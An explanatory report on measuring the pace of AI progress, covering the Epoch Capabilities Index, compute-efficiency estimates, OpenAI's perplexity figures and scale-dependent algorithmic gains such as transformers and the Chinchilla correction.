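All these ratios assume that a point on the ECI represents the same amount of progress at 130 as at 170. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But it is much easier to establish that one model is more capable than another than to establish by how much, and nobody has found a unit of capability that doesn't depend on how it is measured. The gaps between models on the ECI depend on the assumption of a logistic curve, and a curve of a different shape could rank the models in the same order with different gaps.

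The gaps determine whether a trend looks steady. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The table shows this rule applied to four invented models released a year apart, along with their scores on an invented benchmark that follows a logistic curve.

| Model | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 130 | 15 minutes | 50% |
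| Q | 140 | 1 hour | 73% |
| R | 150 | 4 hours | 88% |
| S | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |

On the index, the models gain 10 points every year, so the ratio of the last year's slope to the first year's is 1. In hours, the gain is 45 minutes in the first year and 12 hours in the last, a ratio of 16. On the benchmark, the gain is 23 percentage points in the first year and 7 in the last, a ratio of 0.3. The models and their order are the same in all three columns, but progress is steady on the index, accelerating in hours and slowing on the benchmark.

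The only rescalings that always preserve the slope ratio are those that replace every score y with c·y + d, where c is positive and both constants are the same for all scores. Adding d doesn't change the slopes, and c multiplies both slopes equally, so it cancels in the ratio. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works this way. If water warms by 10 °C in one hour and 20 °C in the next, the increases in Fahrenheit are 18 and 36 degrees, and the ratio is still 2. Epoch AI's decision to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 also leaves the ratio unchanged.

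Any other rescaling that keeps the order of the models stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which changes the slope ratio of at least some series. The right rescaling can turn any series of successive records into a straight line. A claim that capability has accelerated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

This objection applies to the comparison between 14 and 6 points a year. The record-setting non-reasoning models score from 126 to 138 on the ECI, and the reasoning models from 137 to 162. These ranges hardly overlap, so the comparison is between rates of improvement on different parts of the scale. If a point in the upper part represented only 45% as much progress as a point in the lower part, the two groups would have improved equally fast.

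The jump between the groups is more certain, because it depends only on the order of the models. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 142.7. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set a record, came out ten weeks later and scored 137.6, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Stretching the scale can't put GPT-4.5 ahead of o1, and only different benchmarks could.

Another response is to mark human performance on the scale and estimate when models pass it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) does this with four scales instead of one. On these estimates, models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In agentic work, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. In fluid intelligence, they had probably overtaken the average person but not human experts. Stretching a scale never changes the order of models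 and people on it, but the human levels are uncertain too. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model reached a different solution, which moves the crossing dates by months or years. Forecasts of future crossings also depend on the scale's spacing, because they extend a straight line.

### Agreement between measures

The main reply to the objection is that several scales bend at about the same time. METR's time horizon is spaced according to how long tasks take humans, not according to other models' scores. If the bend in the ECI were only a product of how that scale is spaced, there would be no particular reason for the time horizon to bend too. But Epoch AI applied the breakpoint method to the time horizon and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months after the date it found for the ECI.

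The more independent the measures are, the more their agreement proves. The mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, such as FrontierMath, so its agreement adds less than that of a test with no shared benchmarks. The time horizon uses its own tasks, but it is measured on many of the same models, and companies trained those models on similar kinds of work. If training made models better specifically at programming and mathematics, all three measures would show it, and their agreement would be no evidence about other abilities.

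The measures may also share an artefact. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Tests with many steps also magnify small improvements. If a model gets a single step right 90% of the time, it completes ten such steps in a row only 35% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, its score rises by 5 percentage points on single-step tasks and by 25 on ten-step tasks. The logistic curve only partly corrects for this, since the ten-step gain is still more than a third larger than the single-step gain in the curve's units.

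METR's task set also combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. If the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones in 2024, while the ECI was adding new multi-step benchmarks, steady improvement on single steps could make both trends steeper at about the same time. The ECI adjusts for the slope of each benchmark, which removes part of this effect, but it can't remove all of it if the new benchmarks' curves also differ in shape from the old ones.

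Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, but this does not settle whether the steeper trend is real. As a single benchmark, it has no join between old and new tests that could create a false bend. But its straight trend is equally compatible with Epoch AI's explanation that companies didn't train for its conditions, and it may have too little early data to show a real bend. A better test would give old and new models the same tasks, in fields where answers are hard to check, and include both single steps and long chains of them. If progress on the single steps also sped up, the artefact could not explain it.

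The evidence is therefore stronger for the jump of late 2024 than for a lasting doubling of the pace. An artefact can easily make a slope steeper, but it is a less convincing explanation for a 5-point gap between two models released ten weeks apart. Benchmarks that favour reasoning models may still account for part of the gap.

### Release dates and missing models

Even on a perfect scale, a public trend shows when companies release models, not when they develop them. A company's best internal model might improve by exactly 1 point a month while the company cuts the delay between finishing and releasing a model from six months to two over a year. Its best public model would then improve by 16 points that year, although research produced only 12. The slope ratio would be 1.33 without any acceleration in the research. Longer safety tests or a decision to hold back a model would flatten the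 public trend.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company releases a model once a year, the public frontier can be up to a year behind its research. If it switches to monthly releases, the frontier quickly catches up and continues at the old rate. Record-setters on the ECI came about 80 days apart in the non-reasoning series and 53 days apart in the reasoning series. Epoch AI checked for this effect in its April study by drawing straight lines between successive records instead of holding the frontier flat until the next release. The main conclusions did not change.

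The summer of 2026 shows how much timing matters over short periods. After Claude Fable 5 in June, no model set a record on the ECI for 12 weeks. By late August the frontier was 2.5 points below the trend line, and a reader could have concluded that progress was stalling, but by mid-November the frontier was 6 points above the line.

Counting only record-setters introduces a different error, because a model can set a record by being better or by getting a score that is too high by chance. A constant error would not affect the slope, but this one grows with the number of models. If all models were equally capable and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is realistic for recent ECI scores, the best of five would score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of twenty about 3.7. An increase from five to twenty serious competitors would therefore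 raise the record by about 1.4 points on average, even if the models did not improve.

It is also uncertain which models really set records. Using the new method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the two could well be wrong. To avoid selecting for high scores, Epoch AI's April study also tracked the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Progress accelerated among those models too, so neither lucky scores nor the growing number of models is likely to explain all of the acceleration in 2024.

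Models that companies don't release publicly are harder to correct for. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks before it places a model on the ECI. Its September table has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, although METR had put an early version of that model at the limit of its time-horizon tasks in May. Leaving out such a model makes the public frontier too low at first. The frontier then rises too steeply when a public model of similar strength appears, because the company's earlier gains are recorded all at once.

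The same problem affects the November 2026 record. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had tested an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic referred to another internal model. The public score of 174 describes neither the early version nor that internal model, so Anthropic's reported internal slope ratios can differ from the public one even if both are correct.

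## Separating better methods from more computing power

A company can raise its models' benchmark scores by using better training methods or more chips, and the result looks the same either way. A 10-point gain on the ECI might come from cleaner data, a much larger training run, or both.

### Effective compute

Plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, and models that share one training method but differ in size lie roughly on a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because it reaches each level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the gain in compute efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If this year's method reaches last year's best result with a third of the compute, compute efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

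effective compute = compute efficiency × physical compute

Efficiency is set to 1 in a chosen base year. Effective compute is then the amount of compute needed to get the same result with the base year's methods.

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which lets us calculate each factor's share of the growth. The natural logarithms of 5, 3 and 15 are 1.61, 1.10 and 2.71, so better methods account for 1.10 of the 2.71, or about 41%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, better methods account for about 53%.

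Suppose the slope of the capability trend doubles. If the scale rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, then effective compute must be growing by a factor of 15 × 15 = 225 a year, instead of 15. Many combinations of better methods and more computing power would produce that growth.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from methods |
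|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 5× | 45× | 225× | 70% |
| 75× | 3× | 225× | 20% |
| 15× | 15× | 225× | 50% |

The capability graph would have the same bend in either of two cases. If efficiency grows 45-fold a year, researchers make about three and a half years' worth of the old gains in one year. If compute instead grows 75-fold a year, researchers work at exactly the old pace and extra chips account for the whole bend.

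### Matching old results

The simplest way to estimate efficiency is to measure how much compute a newer method needs to match a well-known old result. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

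The share of improvement credited to better methods depends heavily on the chosen performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new method seems to save little. For a hard target, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute or never succeed, so better methods seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and others avoided a single target by fitting one formula to many language models. They used the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A standard formula for the loss is

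L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The other letters are constants. The 2024 study allowed each unit of N and D to become more effective over time, and estimated how fast that effectiveness had to grow to explain the lower losses of newer models. It estimated that efficiency tripled each year from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 64 times, which includes almost every later estimate.

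The study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### An estimate from the capability scale

Ho and colleagues later used their capability scale for the same purpose. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

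C = k ln F + b

The constant k shows how much capability rises with more compute, and b shows how good the model's training method is. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models that one company trained in the same way at several sizes. The method is the same for all of them, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k.
2. Subtract k ln F from the capability of each frontier model. The remainder is b.
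3. Measure how much b rises in a year, and convert this rise into compute. The yearly gain in efficiency is e^(Δb/k).

Only three model families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a sixfold gain in efficiency each year.

The frontier as a whole rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so better methods accounted for a little over half of that. The remaining 0.25 units imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. These figures are close to those in the example where efficiency grows sixfold and compute fivefold.

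The result depends strongly on k, which enters the calculation twice. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the observed rise, so Δb is larger, and the last step then divides Δb by the smaller k. Estimated efficiency grows by a factor of 4 a year with LLaMA 2's k of 0.20, but by a factor of 20 with LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

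Across the three families, the plausible gain ranges from none to 50-fold per year. Methods alone would add between 0.1 and 0.5 capability units a year, out of a total of 0.55, so they could have supplied between about a fifth and nine tenths of the progress.

A company can also set a capability record with mediocre methods and a huge budget. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and found a ninefold gain per year. Both calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but for some methods the proportion depends on scale.

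### How fast cheaper models catch up

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, reports much faster gains in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels, he tracked the least compute any model had yet used to reach that level and measured how fast this minimum fell.

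The median fall across the levels was 16-fold per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The falls at individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

The 30,000-fold figure comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used compute inefficiently, not because methods improved tenfold in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model accounted for most of the overall result, but withdrew the claim after Scher recalculated without them and got 44-fold and 16-fold.

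The commenter still thought the method's estimates were too high, partly because companies increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks. Their predictions were similar, though. Scher expected the minimum compute needed to reach one high score level to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold.

These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. A trend at the frontier depends instead on how far better methods raise the best achievable result. Catch-up can be very fast while the frontier moves slowly, partly because of distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. But training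 DistilBERT required BERT to exist already, and the result was not better than BERT.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image models matching AlexNet | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on the capability scale | 6× | 1–50× |
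| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |

MIRI's range of 2 to 200 belongs to Scher's overall judgement of 20-fold, which also takes other studies into account.

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different things. The 2024 study covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models gained much of their ability in post-training, the stages that follow. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. No estimate fully captures post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

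Gains credited to "better methods" may also include gains from better training data. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should have used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs differ too little to plausibly explain a gain that large. Epoch AI suggests that most of it came from better training data, such as filtered text, text written by other models and practice problems with checkable answers. The rest may come from a few methods whose benefits depend on scale. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so measured efficiency could rise faster because a company spends more on data, even if its researchers are no more productive.

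Prices provide a rough cross-check. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers contribute to that fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and others, who tried to remove both effects and found a gain of about threefold per year. They used only models that anyone can download and divided by the fall in hardware prices. However, these figures are for the cost of running models, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

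Together, the estimates make it very likely that methods improve efficiency several-fold each year, but they are far too imprecise to reveal a change in the rate. Epoch AI's guess is that methods improve efficiency 2- to 50-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, methods would therefore supply between 30% and 71% of the growth in effective compute. Even if the pace of methods doubled, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, it would stay well inside the 2- to 50-fold range.

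### Compute outside the training run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a fairly clear case of progress without a larger pretraining run. Each earlier main GPT release had used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year.

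One reason for the smaller run was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that continuing the old pattern would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 processors for months. Another reason was that researchers had found ways to make models more capable after pretraining that took less computing power.

The same reasoning applies to the bend of 2024, where Ho and colleagues put the frontier's slope at 0.35 units a year before April and 0.69 after. With their average k, effective compute grew about 8-fold a year before the bend and 60-fold a year after it. If physical compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, annual efficiency growth rose from 1.8-fold to 13-fold. If efficiency had instead kept growing 1.8-fold a year, physical compute would have had to grow about 33-fold a year to produce the bend. You calls even a fivefold yearly increase ambitious,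 and GPT-5's training run was smaller than its predecessor's, so larger training runs cannot credibly explain most of the bend.

That makes a change in methods likely, but reasoning models also use far more compute on each answer, and the calculation includes only training compute. Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the older one, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to use. Part of its apparent gain in training efficiency therefore came from shifting compute from training to use.

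Training compute is hard to define, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute should arguably also be counted toward the smaller model's total. Leaving it out makes the smaller model's method look more efficient than it is.

### A metric that companies could report

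Companies know their own compute, so they could estimate efficiency much better than outsiders can. Chan and colleagues include compute efficiency among their fourteen metrics, expressed as a yearly percentage reduction in compute. Ideally, they would have companies report it separately for training and for use. They expect large and sustained gains in this metric if AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and data.

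Percentages make such gains look small. A threefold gain is a 67% reduction and a ninefold gain is an 89% reduction, although the second represents twice the pace of the first. The factor, or its logarithm, is easier to compare from year to year.

To measure the gain properly, a company would train models of several sizes with last year's method and with this year's, and compare how performance changes with size under each. This avoids the main weakness of the public estimates, which compare models that differ in both compute and method. However, the company would have to pay to train models it will never sell. Chan and colleagues suggest focusing on post-training improvements to reduce the cost, and consider incomplete estimates from existing runs better than none.

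The efficiency metric doesn't show why efficiency rose. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all raise it. Larger runs can do so because some methods save more compute at larger scales. An efficiency gain might therefore come from buying more chips rather than from automating research.

The metric also doesn't measure the highest score that anyone can reach. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which reaching 50% takes less computing power every year while the best score stays at 75%. Efficiency at 50% could improve tenfold a year without any progress at the frontier. Conversely, a new method that lifts the best score from 75% to 90% might not reduce the computing power needed to reach 50%. A company would have to report efficiency at several scores, including one near its current best, and that score soon becomes easy to reach. The metric also has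 the faults of the benchmarks it uses, such as saturation.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the best guide to the pace of AI is a model's perplexity after pretraining, which measures how well it predicts text.

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Perplexity is e raised to this power, here about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures are better.

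OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would not cross agreed perplexity limits until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

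A perplexity series can run for many years on the same sample, whereas most benchmarks saturate within three years. It also shows small improvements in pretraining before anyone knows which tasks they will help with. But it misses nearly everything that happens after pretraining, including reasoning, and it has no direct connection to any task people care about.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi observes that OpenAI's published curve shows hardly any improvement in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the models' benchmark scores rose enormously. Perplexity then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward, in 2026. The ECI began rising faster in 2024 and then rose at a steady pace until at least September 2026. Someone using only the ECI would therefore date the acceleration almost two years earlier than someone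 using only perplexity.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and Zvi reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and a model averages 0.91 on them, totalling 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens and an equally good model has the same total, its average is 1.01. The newer model would look worse, and real progress in pretraining could disappear from the graph. This wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Zvi doubts it, but notes that the sample of held-out data is small.

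Companies can compare their values if they use the same sample and tokenizer. Microsoft made this comparison with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the value for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

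Perplexity is harder to turn into a rate of progress, because nobody knows its lowest possible value, the E in the loss formula. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the loss above this floor. If the floor is 0.60, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 cuts the loss above it from 0.31 to 0.16, which corresponds to a 70-fold increase in effective compute. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement cuts the loss above it only from 0.61 to 0.46, which corresponds to a 6-fold increase. OpenAI acknowledges that progress will appear to slow as models approach the floor, even if each small improvement then brings a larger gain in ability.

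Perplexity does not separate better methods from more compute, because a larger training run lowers it just as a better method does. OpenAI published the values without the amount of compute used to reach them, so outsiders can't calculate an efficiency gain. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

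## What scores miss when progress comes from new methods

The formula for effective compute multiplies physical compute by a single efficiency figure, which would be accurate only if a better method helped every training run equally. Many important methods instead help large models enormously and small ones barely, or let a model do something new without raising its score on any existing benchmark. Scores may therefore reflect a discovery only years later, or never.

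### What counts as a new method

A developer can improve a model by running the same training procedure with more compute, adjusting the procedure's settings, or changing its steps. Only the last is a new method. A practical test is whether someone could turn the old procedure into the new one by changing only numbers. If so, the method isn't new. Using ten times more compute changes only a number, and so does using a different learning rate, which sets how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of data. The test isn't exact, since a critic can describe any new step as a setting that used to be off, but it gives sensible answers in most cases.

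A change to data filtering can be an adjustment to an existing method or a new method. Developers discard most of the web text they collect. Raising the quality score that a page needs tunes an existing filter, while training a separate model to predict which pages will improve performance adds a step.

Whether filtering training data helps depends on compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of several sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens of web text and on five filtered versions of it. The models trained on unfiltered text were the worst when compute was low but the best at the highest compute tested. Larger models even learned something from documents whose words had been shuffled. Extrapolating to a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text might become the best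 option at about 10^30 FLOP, hundreds or thousands of times the compute of the largest training runs so far. Filtering therefore still helps, but its advantage should shrink as training runs grow.

Gains from longer reasoning at run time should also be separated into those from more compute and those from new methods. Letting a model write 10,000 words instead of 1,000 before it answers changes a setting and uses more compute. Training the model to use those words well, by rewarding correct answers, is a new method. OpenAI's o1-preview combined the two.

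A change can also be very valuable without being a new method. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan recommended using most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. This correction changes only the balance between model size and text, but it reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at the scale of large 2025 models.

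### Where the efficiency gains came from

That tenfold figure comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, who tried to trace efficiency gains to particular changes. They started from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which estimated threefold growth a year, or a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the changes examined concern the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017 to replace designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones.

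Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, in which they replaced one part of a system at a time and measured the effect. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change to the transformer | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Adam-type optimizer (a rule for updating the model) instead of a simpler one | 1.87× |
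| Rescaling signals before each block of the model instead of after | 1.87× |
| Newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44× |
| Newer activation function (the formula each unit applies) | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Even these figures overstate the combined gain. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes, excluding the optimizer, predicts a 3.43-fold improvement, but reversing all four at once made the model only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. The small-scale gains, together with published estimates for changes they didn't test, came to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

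They then trained LSTMs and transformers at increasing sizes. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The widening gap follows from how loss falls with compute. For each design, the loss above its floor E is roughly

L − E = A / C^α

where C is compute and A and α are constants. If two designs have the same α, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of about 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage then grows with its compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. From 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP there are eight tenfold steps, which turn an advantage of 6.3 into one of about 8,000.

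On this basis, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Scale-dependent changes accounted for a factor of 2,700, or 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else for a factor of only 2.6. They project a total gain over an LSTM of 21,400-fold for the largest runs of 2025, which the trend they used puts at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction make up 91% of that gain, also on a logarithmic scale. Reversing all the later changes to the transformer hardly altered its α.

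The totals are uncertain, partly because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the result for 10^23 comes from extending the lines by five orders of magnitude. A revised version of the paper lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. The LSTM might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs. Changing the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, would give totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress across that range, so this finding is more reliable than any of the totals.

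### Why efficiency has no single value

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single efficiency figure with a function f(C). If an old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). f(C) is a constant, such as 3, if the new method helps equally at every scale. For a scale-dependent method, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute, so it has to be stated for a particular C.

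*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, compares efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute, drawing on an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it did, the methods in that analysis became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain came from a single change, the move to transformers.

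The choice of reference model matters just as much. Suppose a company invents nothing new and trains ever larger models with one fixed design, a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the company's efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they assume that an ordinary transformer needs twice as much compute as the modern design at every scale.

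Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain by assuming that the benefit of new methods does not depend on how much compute is used. They acknowledge that methods might instead make capability rise faster with compute, and leave measuring this effect to later work. If the effect is large, some of the sixfold gain comes from using old discoveries on more chips.

### Replies and later evidence

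Epoch AI finds scale dependence plausible but doubts that it explains everything. Capabilities kept improving over a year when training compute grew little, and better data would explain this more easily than methods that need larger runs.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment, compared the gains from better data and better model designs. It combined publicly known designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The newest data and design together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied.

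The experiment doesn't refute Gundlach and colleagues, because it began after the move to transformers and its runs were too small to show many scale-dependent gains. The filtering experiments suggest that better data may also matter less in larger models. According to the post, many new designs mainly helped by keeping training stable and memory use manageable, which made very large runs possible. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure whether a design prevents a run at 10^25 FLOP from failing.

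Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated how much gains depend on scale. They assigned mixtures of experts a constant twofold gain, but in two other papers the gain grows with compute. Those papers differ widely on its size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large runs but offers a different reason. Researchers may have found such methods because their companies were buying more compute and wanted ways to use it. With fixed compute, they might have looked for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do. If so, past progress at small scale is a poor guide to what people or AI systems could discover without more chips.

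### Methods that pay off late

The Chinchilla correction shows how a large possible gain can stay hidden. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, following the 2020 advice wastes compute by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 9 at 2 × 10^23. At 10^20 FLOP, the waste was too small to justify much effort to find the mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years partly for this reason and partly because the comparison required many massive training runs.

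Models trained between 2020 and 2022 thus scored lower than their compute allowed. Once companies applied the correction, their scores could catch up quickly, even if researchers were working no faster than before. The transformer's effect lasted longer. It was introduced in 2017, but according to Gundlach and colleagues, its growing advantage over older designs was still adding to measured progress in 2025.

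Other methods become valuable only after a second discovery. The optimizer Adam came out in 2014, three years before the transformer, but most of the best LSTMs used simpler optimizers. With transformers, Adam nearly doubled efficiency in the ablations. Part of its value also depends on hardware. To spread training over thousands of chips, companies need large batches, meaning that the model processes many examples between updates, and the simpler optimizer performed very badly with batches of more than 128 examples. With very small batches, other researchers found almost no difference between the two optimizers. Anyone judging Adam by the LSTM records of 2016 would have seen little sign of its later importance.

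### New abilities and lower costs

A benchmark measures only the abilities it tests. Early transformers needed so much memory for long texts that using them on whole books or large programs was impractical. Changes from 2019 onward reduced the memory needed, at first with some loss of quality and later with much less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes these changes as very important but cannot quantify them. A benchmark of one-paragraph questions would show no gain from them, even though they let models do work that had been impractical. Benchmarks also miss new abilities, such as handling images or using software tools, until someone writes tests for them.

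Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks of AI research mainly cover software engineering, not generating research ideas or choosing among them. This is a serious gap, because a method that made models much better at picking promising experiments might barely change their scores on these benchmarks, though it could speed up AI research more than another gain in programming would.

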